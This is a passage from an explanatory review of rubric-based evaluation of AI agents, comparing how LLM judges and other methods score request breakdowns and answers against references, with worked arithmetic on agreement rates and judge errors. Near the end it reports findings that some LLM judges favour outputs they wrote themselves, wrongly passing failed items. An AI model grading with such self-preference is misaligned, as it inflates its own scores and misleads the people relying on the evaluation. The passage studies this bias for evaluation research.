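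GPT-4o is weak on both measures. F1 alone would rank it well above DeepSeek-v3.2, although the requirements DeepSeek-v3.2 lists are more likely to be right.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 differ by only 2.3 points in recall. That is less than the standard deviation of GPT-5's recall in the November version, which was 2.5 points when averaging five runs per task. The 5.7-point difference in precision is more likely to be real.

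The experts' scores call for more caution. They are identical to two decimal places in both versions, although the tasks and the number of reference items changed. Tou and colleagues may have carried them over from November, which would mean that the experts and the models in the table did different tasks. The experts also belong to one of the two groups that built the benchmark, so they probably knew how its rubrics tend to divide up a request. Their 98% shows that people can match the rubrics almost perfectly, but an outside shopper might not.

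Models' scores from the two versions are not comparable either. GPT-5's precision was 91.49% in November and 80.97% in February, while its recall changed by only one point. Shorter rubrics could explain this, because they leave more of an agent's sub-demands unmatched. The judge's instructions also changed. The November version prints a single prompt that labels the whole breakdown at once and lacks the explicit ban on expansion and reduction.

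### Newer models

All four models in the table are now out of date, and the published ShoppingComp results include no models newer than the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The nearest recent evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested ten models in 2026 on 169 cases based on real shopping conversations. Experts wrote separate criteria for each case, some for whether the reply addresses the user's goal and others for whether it respects the user's requirements.

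| | Goal alignment (%) | Requirement adherence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.2 | 95.6 |

These figures measure the quality of the finished reply, not precision and recall, and an agent can write a good reply without listing every requirement. The models also had an easier job in some respects, since they received a fixed set of product records and a prompt that told them to follow the user's current needs. Still, a model that missed two-thirds of what users wanted could hardly reach 95.6% on requirement adherence, so DeepSeek-v3.2's 31.19% recall is a poor predictor of its successor's recall.

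Comparing new models with old ones on ShoppingComp would not be perfectly fair, because agents search the live web. Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *WebMall*, a benchmark built on simulated online shops, point out that experiments can be reproduced exactly only in offline environments. Changes to the web affect Scenario Coverage less than the product scores, since the reference items stay the same when prices and stock change. But an agent that finds different products may also write a different checklist.

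### From agreement on items to agreement on answers

Tou and colleagues checked their judges against human labels, separately for reports and for products. The reports include the breakdown. For products, the judge searches the web to see whether a product meets the rubric.

| | Agreement per item | Agreement per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 94.5% | 75.6% |
| Products | 81% | 84% |

Combining the items into one result per question lowers agreement by 19 points for reports but raises it by 3 points for products, probably because the rules for combining items differ between the two.

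For reports, suppose the judge and the human agree on a question only if they agree on every item. If each item has a 94.5% chance of agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all five items in a rubric agree is

0.945⁵ ≈ 0.754

or about 75%, almost exactly the published figure. A judge that is wrong on roughly one item in eighteen is then wrong somewhere in one question out of four.

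The close match is partly luck, though. The average February task has 3.8 reference items, for which the same formula gives about 80%. The November version also has the 75.6% figure, but its tasks averaged 8.6 items, which would give 62%. The human-labelled test set may have had rubrics of a different length. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult questions, leaving more of the others error-free.

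The November version instead attributes the 75.6% to stricter report criteria, which require both correct use of the rubric and sound reasoning. This explanation doesn't fit the item-level figures. If reports were harder to judge, agreement on single items should be lower for reports than for products, but it is 13.5 points higher.

The judge and a human can agree on whether a product passes while disagreeing about individual requirements, because a product fails if it misses even one. Suppose the human rejects a vacuum because it is too heavy and costs too much. If the judge accepts the weight but also finds the price too high, both still reject the vacuum.

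How often this happens depends on how many items pass. Suppose a rubric has four independent items, the judge and the human agree on each item 81% of the time, and both pass items equally often. If 64% of items pass, most products fail at least one item, and agreement on the final verdict is 84%, which matches the published figure. If 90% of items pass, agreement falls to 53%, because one wrong rejection is often enough to change the verdict. In the November results, the products models recommended met between 21% and 62% of rubric items on average, so rejections were common.

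The 94.5% figure is the relevant one for precision and recall, which average many separate verdicts. An all-or-nothing score for the whole breakdown depends on the question-level verdict, and 75.6% is low for that purpose. A different judge could easily reverse the ranking of two agents whose all-or-nothing scores differ by a few points.

The 94.5% agreement is for the grading of reports, which also covers the agent's reasoning, so agreement on the two Scenario Coverage prompts alone could be higher or lower. It is also a plain percentage, not corrected for chance as Cohen's kappa is.

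The judge may wrongly pass items more often than it wrongly fails them. The experts' recall of 97.88% means that the judge failed only about 2% of the reference items when grading their breakdowns. If it disagreed with humans on 5.5% of those items, as it did overall, then it passed at least 3.4% that a human would have failed.

### Three judges compared

LLM judges may favour answers from their own model family, so Tou and colleagues also tried two other judges. All three graded the same three agents on product satisfaction, the average share of rubric items that the recommended products meet. These are the November results:

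| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-v3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.13% | 46.23% | 38.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.79% | 43.44% | 36.13% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with thinking | 37.00% | 35.33% | 30.59% |

All three judges rank the agents in the same order, but the scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5's score drops by almost 12 points when DeepSeek-v3.1 replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which is more than the gap between some of the agents. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared.

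Tou and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro shows minimal bias towards itself because it ranks GPT-5 higher, but a biased judge can still rank a better competitor first. A more informative test is whether the gap between two agents changes with the judge. GPT-5 leads Gemini by 2.3 points when Gemini is the judge and by 2.8 and 2.4 points with the other judges, so there is little sign of bias in that pair. Gemini leads DeepSeek by 10.8 points when Gemini is the judge, but by only 5.5 when DeepSeek is. That difference could reflect self-preference, but DeepSeek also gives every agent lower scores, which could narrow the gap, and scores vary by 2 to 4 points between runs.

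Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed with humans most often, at 75.6%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 68% for DeepSeek-v3.1. Its lead over GPT-4o is small and would amount to about four questions on a test set of 145.

A more basic limit of the comparison as evidence about breakdowns is that product satisfaction is a different task from Scenario Coverage. Grading a product requires the judge to find specifications online and decide which sources to trust, while grading a breakdown only requires comparing pieces of text. A judge that is good at finding a vacuum's weight may still accept "riding" as a match for "horseback riding".

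## Other ways to compare a breakdown or an answer with a reference

ShoppingComp uses an LLM to decide whether two requirements match. Other evaluations use people, word overlap, fixed codes or a program that carries out the plan. The choice of method determines which mistakes lower the score.

### Nuggets and pyramids

Scoring a text against a list of small pieces of content predates LLMs. TREC is a series of evaluation workshops organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2003 its question-answering track included questions with no single short answer, such as "What is a golden parachute?" Ellen Voorhees's overview of that track describes how assessors listed the facts, or *nuggets*, that a good answer could contain. They marked each nugget as *vital* or *okay*, then checked by hand which ones an answer expressed, whatever its wording.

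Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contained. Okay nuggets didn't raise recall, but there was no penalty for including them. Assessors couldn't reliably count the separate facts in prose, so the track based precision on length instead. Each vital or okay nugget in the answer added 100 characters, not counting spaces, to its length allowance, and precision fell once the answer exceeded that allowance. For example, an answer with four nuggets had an allowance of 400 characters, so if it ran to 600, its precision was 1 − 200/600, or 0.67. This problem doesn't arise with a breakdown, which is already a list, so a grader can check each entry.

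Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) introduced the Pyramid method, which uses several references to measure how important each piece of content is. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators identify the pieces of content in their summaries. Each piece's weight is the number of summaries that express it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its content divided by the highest total possible with the same number of pieces. If it expresses three pieces with weights 4, 2 and 1, and the three heaviest pieces have weights 4, 4 and 3, it scores 7/11, or 0.64.

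Both methods rely on people to recognise a match, which makes them tolerant of different wording but slow.

### Matching by words or codes

The simplest way to automate matching is to count shared words. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) used this method in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* to check plans for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent moves around, picks up keys and opens doors. They wrote the correct subgoals, or intermediate steps, for 20 tasks by hand. A subgoal in the model's plan matches a reference subgoal if it contains at least half of the reference's content words, which exclude common words such as "the" and anything shorter than three characters. Coverage is the share of reference subgoals that the plan matches in the right order.

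The model, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, had a mean coverage of 54.8%. Its plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the references, and an average of 5.3 matched no reference subgoal. The model often wrote low-level steps such as "Turn left to face the wall" where the reference had "go to the key". Such steps may be part of the same route as the reference subgoal but share no words with it, so the 54.8% reflects both planning errors and differences in wording.

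Applied to the vacuum request, the same rule makes mistakes in both directions:

| Reference item | Closest entry in the breakdown | By word overlap | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: cordless | D1: runs on a battery without a cord | Not covered | Covered |
| R2: stores in a small space | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| R3: lifts cat hair and does not clog with it | D2: lifts cat hair | Covered | Covered, with D3 |
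| R4: light enough for a bad back | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| R5: costs at most $300 | D4: costs at most $200 | Covered | Not covered |

"Cordless" doesn't appear in D1, so R1 fails. The amount in D4 is wrong, but R5 passes because D4 contains "costs", which is half of R5's content words. Recall is 2/5 in both columns, so the total doesn't show either error.

A wording mismatch can also disrupt the agent itself. In a separate trial by Hounwanou and colleagues, the software moved to the next subgoal only when an event in the game matched a phrase such as "unlock the door". The model's wording never matched these phrases, so the agent stayed on its first subgoal throughout all three training runs.

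Fixed codes make matching unambiguous. In the satellite-security benchmark by Oliveira and colleagues, each step of a plan identifies a technique by its code in SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. A step matches only if its code is identical to one in the reference, so a closely related technique gets no credit. Anyone can reproduce the scores from the published outputs.

However, the scorer ignores the action written next to the code, so a step with the right code and a useless action still gets full credit. Formatting can also affect the score more than content does. When the 7-billion-parameter model received only the objective and the list of candidates, its recall was 0.13 and its precision 0.09. A more lenient program that picked up codes anywhere in the output raised these to 0.74 and 0.47, because the model had chosen many of the right techniques but hadn't listed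 them in the format the first program required.

The reference can also contain the wrong code. Oliveira and colleagues corrected a step about counterfeit satellite-navigation signals because its code belonged to a different technique. Before the correction, a plan with the right code would have lost credit.

The benchmark also scores whether the steps are in the right order, but only for steps that match the reference. The smallest model with extra training scored 0.73 for order. That score is almost meaningless because only four of the model's 30 plans contained two or more matching steps, which left four pairs to compare.

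Codes would suit a shopping agent that translates requests into a shop's own filters, such as "cordless: yes" and "maximum price: 300". To use them for free text like "light enough for a bad back", someone would first have to decide which filter it corresponds to.

### Sorting the entries by hand

A grader who reads every entry can do more than mark it right or wrong. In *AutoEval*, Sun, Hua and Xia (2025) had LLMs break 93 smartphone tasks into *substates*, which are things that should appear on the screen as an agent carries out the task. The researchers wrote their own substates for the same tasks and used them to assess the LLMs' substates by hand.

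| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written substates covered | 93.28% | 93.94% |
| Generated substates that are redundant | 10.49% | 19.85% |
| Generated substates that are optional | 9.82% | 8.13% |
| Generated substates that are incorrect | 1.56% | 1.70% |

One optional substate requires the search bar to contain the name "Chen". An agent can open Chen's contact page without searching, so a successful run may never reach that state. One redundant case checks the same details on both the page for adding a contact and the finished contact page. An incorrect substate requires a confirmation page that doesn't exist in the app.

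Precision depends heavily on which labels count as errors. If only incorrect substates count, both models have a precision of about 98%. If redundant and optional substates count too, precision falls to 78% for GPT-4o and 70% for DeepSeek V3, assuming no substate has two labels. A plain right-or-wrong score would depend on an unstated decision about how to count redundant and optional substates.

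Sun and colleagues use the generated lists to grade phone agents. An agent completes a task only if the judge confirms every substate, so one nonexistent page makes the task impossible to pass. Sun and colleagues argue instead that incorrect substates do no harm, because the judge never marks them as reached. The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with 448 substates, of which 7 are incorrect and 44 optional. Up to 7 of the 93 tasks could be impossible, and up to 44 could fail an agent for taking a shortcut past an optional substate.

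Optional entries are common here because substates include the intermediate states on the way to the goal. For "Mark Hamlet as read", GPT-4o listed five substates, including the library page and the button, but the user asked only for the last, in which the book is marked as read. A breakdown into requirements should contain fewer optional entries.

### Carrying out the plan

Two good plans for the same task can differ, so comparing a plan with a single reference list can penalise a valid alternative. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this comparison by executing the plan. A model receives a full description of a grid world and a mission such as "open a green door then pick the red ball", and writes a list of subgoals, which a bot then carries out. The bot isn't given the mission, so it can't supply a goal that the model left out, but it can add intermediate steps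 such as fetching a key for a locked door.

The benchmark reports three measures:

- *Comprehension Rate* is the share of missions that succeed when the bot may add as many subgoals as it needs.
- *Precision Rate* is the share that succeed when the bot may add none.
- The *Assistance Curve Integral* measures how much work the plan saves the bot. For a successful mission it is (*M* − *N*) / *M*, with a minimum of 0. *M* is the number of subgoals the bot needs when it plans the mission alone, and *N* is the number it adds to the model's plan. If *M* is 8 and *N* is 2, the score is 0.75.

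Unlike precision in the usual sense, the Precision Rate falls when steps are missing, and it is closer to an all-or-nothing score for the whole plan.

Across seven models, Comprehension Rates ranged from 76% to 89% and Precision Rates from 36% to 72%. On missions that take the bot ten or more subgoals, no model's plan succeeded without help, but 53% to 72% of plans succeeded with it. The models usually included the main goals but left out intermediate steps. In one mission, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 listed the red door that the instructions mentioned but none of the other doors on the route. Newer models have since replaced all seven and may do better on long missions.

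Executing a plan shows which omissions matter, which comparing two lists cannot do. It is less effective at finding added subgoals, since an unnecessary one affects the result only if it interferes with the task. The result also depends on the bot's conventions. For example, the bot normally adds a step to drop an object after certain missions, and a plan without that step can fail the unaided test. Malek and colleagues also found that an ambiguous definition in their prompt had lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score.

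The method needs a simulated world and a fixed set of commands. For shopping, the nearest equivalent would be to filter a catalogue by the agent's breakdown and check whether the remaining products suit the user. The vacuum breakdown would let heavy machines through, exposing the missing weight limit. The HEPA requirement would go unnoticed as long as some suitable vacuums had a HEPA filter.

### Rebuilding the answer from the steps

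*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tests a breakdown without a reference list. One model split maths and date problems into steps, each with an intermediate answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then received the steps and their answers, but not the original question or the final answer. If it worked out the correct final answer, the steps counted as covering the problem.

Coverage was about 99% on two of the three sets of problems and 87.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These figures may be too high, because a strong model can fill in a missing step by itself, which lets an incomplete breakdown pass. An and colleagues also discarded every problem on which the model that wrote the steps made a mistake at any stage, leaving 773 of the 1,324 problems in the hardest set. If the coverage test used only the remaining problems, it left out the breakdowns most likely to fail.

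They measure redundancy separately, as the share of pairs of steps with the same answer. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three and bakes with four. One step subtracts the four eggs and gets 9, and the next calculates how many eggs are left and gets 9 again. The measure correctly counts this pair as redundant, but it would also count two unrelated steps that happen to have the same answer.

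An unnecessary step doesn't prevent the solver from reaching the answer, so reconstruction tests coverage but not correctness. It also requires a single right answer, which the vacuum request doesn't have.

### Precision and recall for finished answers

The same two questions work for a finished answer once it is broken into a list. Yu and colleagues do this for 224 legal questions with a method called DeCE. Attorneys wrote a reference answer to each question and divided it into required information and helpful information, such as supporting cases. An LLM then lists the statements in the model's answer and draws up a list of criteria from the required information. Precision is the share of statements that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of criteria that the model's answer meets.

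As with TREC's okay nuggets, helpful information can support a statement, but leaving it out doesn't lower recall.

One of their examples concerns expert affidavits in medical malpractice cases in Minnesota. The reference answer gives four criteria:

| Criterion | Corresponding statement in the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Cites the case *Brown-Wilbert* | None |
| Explains that section 145.682 governs these dismissals | Cites section 145.682 for the affidavit requirements |
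| First affidavit must accompany the summons | States this requirement |
| Second affidavit is due within 180 days | States this requirement |

The answer meets three of the four, so recall is 0.75. Yu and colleagues publish only the totals, but the one the answer fails is clearly the missing case.

To compute precision, the LLM extracts six statements from the answer. Three are in the table. The others are a general description of what the plaintiff must serve, a reference to another statute (section 544.42), and a different case, *Demgen*. The reference answer supports four of the six, so precision is 0.67. F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision, is 0.73.

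*Demgen* may be one of the two unsupported statements. If so, the answer loses credit because the attorneys didn't list the case, even if it is a sound authority. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest accepting other cases that establish the same rule.

To test the method, legal experts scored 100 answers for precision and recall. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the experts' scores and those of three automatic methods, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPTScore uses an LLM to rate precision and recall directly. RAGChecker splits both the answer and the reference into claims and compares them.

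| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

DeCE's advantage is almost entirely in recall. For precision, checking every statement separately did no better than asking for a rating. Choosing the right items seems to matter more than separating precision from recall. RAGChecker also separates them, so the separation can't explain the difference. But RAGChecker treats every claim in the reference answer as equally important, while DeCE tests recall only on what the attorneys marked as required.

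The comparison also favours DeCE in some ways. The experts scored recall as DeCE does, by checking whether answers satisfied criteria. When experts instead gave GPT-4o's answers a single overall grade, DeCE's F2 correlated with that grade at only 0.46, compared with 0.59 for an LLM that also gave a single grade. Only one expert scored each answer, so agreement between experts is unknown.

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,050 samples from 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. For each rubric item, such as the remedy sought in a lawsuit, its grading method (CLEAR) extracts the relevant content from both the model's output and a human-written reference, then compares the two extracts. The item counts towards precision if the reference extract contains everything in the model's extract, and towards recall if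 the model's extract contains everything in the reference extract.

If the reference lists damages and an injunction as the remedy and the model lists only damages, the item counts towards precision but not recall. This design avoids having to decide which entries to pair, because both extracts belong to the same item.

But the method never extracts content that fits no rubric item. If the vacuum rubric had fields for power source, storage, cleaning, weight and price, the HEPA filter would fit none of them, so it wouldn't lower precision. The method therefore finds mistakes within the expected topics but misses additions outside them.

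Its results show why a grader should check more than whether a topic is present. Models produced content for over 67% of the required items, but the best of the 11 models, all now superseded, had an average F1 of only 26.8%. Ruan and colleagues justify using GPT-4o as the judge by its agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89), but the two LLMs could share the same errors.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, break down the request instead of the answer. Their benchmark has 150 tasks based on trending topics, with 3,546 rubric items. One task is to list the Chinese universities in the top 100 of a 2026 ranking and analyse their strengths and weaknesses. LLMs and human experts divide each task into subtasks according to three rules:

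- *Atomicity*: a subtask normally contains one type of constraint. Limits on scope, such as a date range, can't stand alone and have to be part of another subtask.
- *Coverage*: together, the subtasks include every requirement of the task.
- *Traceability*: every subtask comes from the original task.

Coverage and traceability closely match the two passes for grading a breakdown, and traceability would exclude the HEPA filter. However, they are instructions for writing the reference, and the benchmark doesn't require the agent to write its own breakdown.

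The judge first scores whether the agent's report follows the instruction in each subtask, as 0, 0.5 or 1. That score then serves as a weight for the subtask's factual accuracy and for the quality of its reasoning. Suppose three subtasks score 1, 0.5 and 0 for instruction following, and the first two score 0.8 and 0.4 for factual accuracy. Overall factuality is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

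The factuality score excludes the third subtask, so the omission isn't penalised a second time as a factual error. But an agent could raise its factuality score by skipping the subtasks it is least sure about. This would lower its instruction-following score, so readers need to consider the two scores together.

All 17 systems scored at least 0.917 for instruction following, while factuality ranged from 0.612 to 0.835. The systems therefore differed little in how well they covered the request. But the rules for writing tasks exclude ambiguous wording, so these scores barely measure how well the systems cover needs that a user only implies.

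To set weights, Han and colleagues asked the people who wrote each task how useful a report would be if it failed only one particular subtask. A subtask gets the highest priority if failing it makes the whole report useless.

### What an LLM judge adds, and what it costs

An LLM judge that compares meanings can correct both errors in the word-overlap table, by matching "runs on a battery without a cord" to "cordless" and rejecting $200 as a match for $300. It can also match R3 to D2 and D3 combined. The method works on free text and needs no catalogue of codes, simulated world or single right answer, so it is the only automatic method here that suits most everyday requests.

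Automated judges are fairly cheap to run. Sun and colleagues paid about two cents to judge one run of a phone agent. Han and colleagues compared four judges whose average costs ranged from $0.45 to $2.53, and the cheapest was also the most accurate on instruction following. By comparison, Yu and colleagues estimate that a legal expert needs about 45 minutes to evaluate one answer.

A larger drawback is that the score now includes the judge's mistakes. The best judge tested by Sun and colleagues was right on 94.35% of substates in an agent's runs. In one case, judges saw that descending order was not selected but failed to infer that the songs were in ascending order of duration. A program that compares codes or numbers doesn't make this kind of mistake and gives the same result every time, so it makes sense to use one for fixed values such as price limits and leave only the rest to the judge.

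Researchers also have to check the judge against people, which brings back some of the human work and is easy to get wrong. Han and colleagues report that their judge was 96.5% accurate on instruction following, compared with 88.4% for human annotators. But the experts who settled the correct labels saw both sets of verdicts first, so the judge's verdicts may have influenced them and inflated its lead over the annotators.

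## How LLM judges compare with human graders

A fair test of an LLM judge needs human labels that the judge's verdicts haven't influenced. RuVerBench, by Peng and colleagues, is such a test. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one output from an LLM agent with one yes-or-no rubric item. Two groups of annotators labeled the cases without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdicts.

The outputs are research reports in 1,615 cases and coding trajectories in the other 843. A coding trajectory is the full record of a coding agent's messages and actions. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the trajectories average 49,400.

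The research-report half of RuVerBench is close to the coverage pass, although the benchmark contains no request breakdowns. In that half, the judge decides whether the text "adequately covers the specific criterion", and its prompt states that the verdicts will be used to calculate recall. Nothing in the benchmark corresponds to the correctness pass.

### Judges and annotators on the same items

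Peng and colleagues tested 18 models. They report balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of rubric item for each kind of output.

| | Research reports (%) | Coding trajectories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Hired annotators | 95.40 | 94.76 |
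| Internal annotators | 93.58 | 86.24 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.49 | 90.50 |

Balanced accuracy matters here because the coding agents satisfied 698 of their 843 items, so a judge that marked every item as satisfied would be right 83% of the time.

The best judge for each of the two kinds of output scores about as well as the human average and falls between the two human groups. However, the human scores depend on how Peng and colleagues set the final labels. They rechecked only the 9.6% of items on which the two groups disagreed, so both groups count as right on the rest. With two possible verdicts, exactly one group is right about each disputed item. The groups' error rates therefore add up to 9.6%, and their average plain accuracy must be 95.2%, however hard the items were. This means the human average depends only on how often the two groups agreed.

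This favours the humans, because if both groups made the same mistake, it became the official label and a judge that got the item right lost credit. But picking the top judge in each column from 18 on the same data favours the judges, and no single model is best in both columns. A well-chosen judge therefore seems about as reliable as one trained annotator, but not necessarily as reliable as two annotators whose disagreements someone has settled.

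Small differences between judges' scores on coding mean little, because only 145 coding items have a "not satisfied" label. If these are spread evenly, the smallest category has about 15, and one more wrong verdict among those 15 lowers a judge's overall score by 0.8 points.

The benchmark may also be easier than many real rubrics, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous items and items that combine several independent conditions. That filtering might have excluded the vacuum rubric's R3 ("lifts cat hair and does not clog with it") and ShoppingComp's long monitor item.

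### Short answers can be hard too

A breakdown is usually a few lines long, so it should be easier to judge than a text of thousands of words, but short texts can still be difficult to grade. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 rubric items for chat answers.

Pan and colleagues took their labels mainly from LLMs. They first had four models grade every answer against its whole rubric, and discarded the items on which all four agreed. The same models then graded the disputed items one at a time. If they now agreed, the item went into the Easy set. If not, two further models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments. Pan and colleagues put the items on which these two agreed into the Hard set and discarded the rest.

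| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

These balanced accuracies are much lower than the best ones on RuVerBench, but the two tests select items differently. Pan and colleagues kept only items on which four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had disagreed. At least one of the four had therefore given the wrong verdict on every Hard item, so a low score for Claude is partly a result of the selection. o3 had the highest score on the Hard items, partly because it had helped decide their labels.

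The labels also limit how high any judge can score. People who checked a sample of 160 items agreed with the labels on 85.0% of them (kappa 0.702), so a judge that always matched those people would score only about 85%. RubricEval shows that judges disagree about many short answers, but it can't measure how often a good judge is wrong on a typical short answer.

### Newer judges

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as judges on 2,464 rubric items for investment-banking work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two practising bankers labelled each item, with 92.1% agreement (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The judge was an agent that could open the files and run code. Judges were scored by F1 on finding the items that the work failed, so a judge that passes everything gets zero.

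| Model used as judge | F1 on failed items | Cost of grading the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | $45.17 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

Newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-6.1-Sol scored below the much smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, and the two models that led RuVerBench are still competitive. Accuracy also depends on the kind of item being judged. The older Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 4.8% when checking a stated figure but 16.1% when judging visual presentation.

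Medical items are harder for LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts with physicians' verdicts on chatbot answers from the HealthBench benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the physicians on 79.6% of items, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. All three are fast, cheap models run with default settings, so stronger models may do better.

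Results are better on phone tasks. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone according to a user's preferences, reports 95.7% agreement between the LLM judge and human labels on the rubric items for 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. Only one person labelled each run, so these figures can't be compared with agreement between human graders.

*iPrefBench* also illustrates why judges' correctness verdicts are rarely tested. The benchmark measures precision for the information an agent requests from the user, but human graders and the judge divided the requests into different pieces, so their verdicts could not be compared item by item. A breakdown is already a list, so human graders and the judge can grade the same items.

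### Two kinds of mistake

Peng and colleagues read through the best judges' mistakes and found two main patterns.

In a *partial satisfaction error*, the judge passes an item although the output meets only part of it. One item required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report based on its overall time frame and missed older evidence inside it, even though the prompt had told the judge to fail anything that "only partially addresses" a criterion.

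In a *requirement expansion error*, the judge adds a condition that isn't in the rubric, then fails the item because the report doesn't meet it. For example, one report satisfied an item by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the item because the report didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

Some mistakes fit neither pattern well. One rubric item required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English, which replaced the rubric's rule with a different one.

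Peng and colleagues observed these errors in verdicts on finished outputs. The following table infers what the same errors would do to a breakdown.

| | Coverage verdict | Correctness verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | The agent lists "lifts cat hair" but not clogging, and the judge counts R3 as covered. Recall is too high. | The agent lists "lifts cat hair and has a HEPA filter", and the judge accepts it because the first half is right. Precision is too high. |
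| Requirement expansion | The agent lists "runs on a battery without a cord", and the judge says R1 is not covered because there is no minimum battery life. Recall is too low. | The judge rejects "lifts cat hair" because it doesn't mention clogging, although the rules allow an entry to state one part of an item. Precision is too low. |

A judge's false passes and false fails can cancel out in an average, but they also make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of the reference items that a breakdown misses and wrongly fails 5% of those it covers. An agent with a true recall of 0.90 then scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865, and an agent with a true recall of 0.30 scores 0.355, so the measured gap between them is 0.51 instead of 0.60.

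In general, if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents,

measured gap = true gap × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1)

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 94.7% preserves 89% of the gap between two agents' scores, one with 85% preserves 70%, and one with 75% preserves 50%. The ranking stays the same on average, but agents with close scores become harder to tell apart.

The assumption fails if a judge is more lenient towards some agents. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using rubric items that a program could check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when they had written the output themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A judge from a different model family than the agent is therefore safer.

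### Do judges make the same mistakes?

Combining several judges can correct many errors if the judges make different mistakes. On RuVerBench, the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low and conclude that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the item is.

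But even unrelated judges would share a few mistakes by chance. Suppose overlap means the share of items that both judges got wrong, out of all items that at least one got wrong. Two judges that err independently on 7% of items, roughly the rate for research, would have an overlap of about 4%. At the coding error rate of about 13%, the overlap would be about 7%. The actual overlaps are roughly three to four times as high. An overlap of 16.1% means that when one judge is wrong about a research item, the other is also wrong 28% of the time.

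Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that chooses among fixed answers without writing any text. On Jev's most confident mistakes, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. This result seems at first to contradict Peng and colleagues.

Several differences explain most of the contrast. The 96.0% comes from rating scales, where judges that all tend to rate low will often give the same wrong rating. It also covers only the most confident mistakes, mostly on items where the human raters disagreed with each other, so some of the labels are doubtful. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous items. On HealthBench's yes-or-no items, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of a second classifier's confident mistakes, compared with 24.8% expected by chance. Both studies therefore suggest that judges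 share more mistakes than expected by chance, but far from all of them.

Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) used a panel of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and had a model rewrite the rubric clauses the judges disagreed on. On a set of news summaries, the judges' Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several graders, rose by 0.069, but the panel's agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

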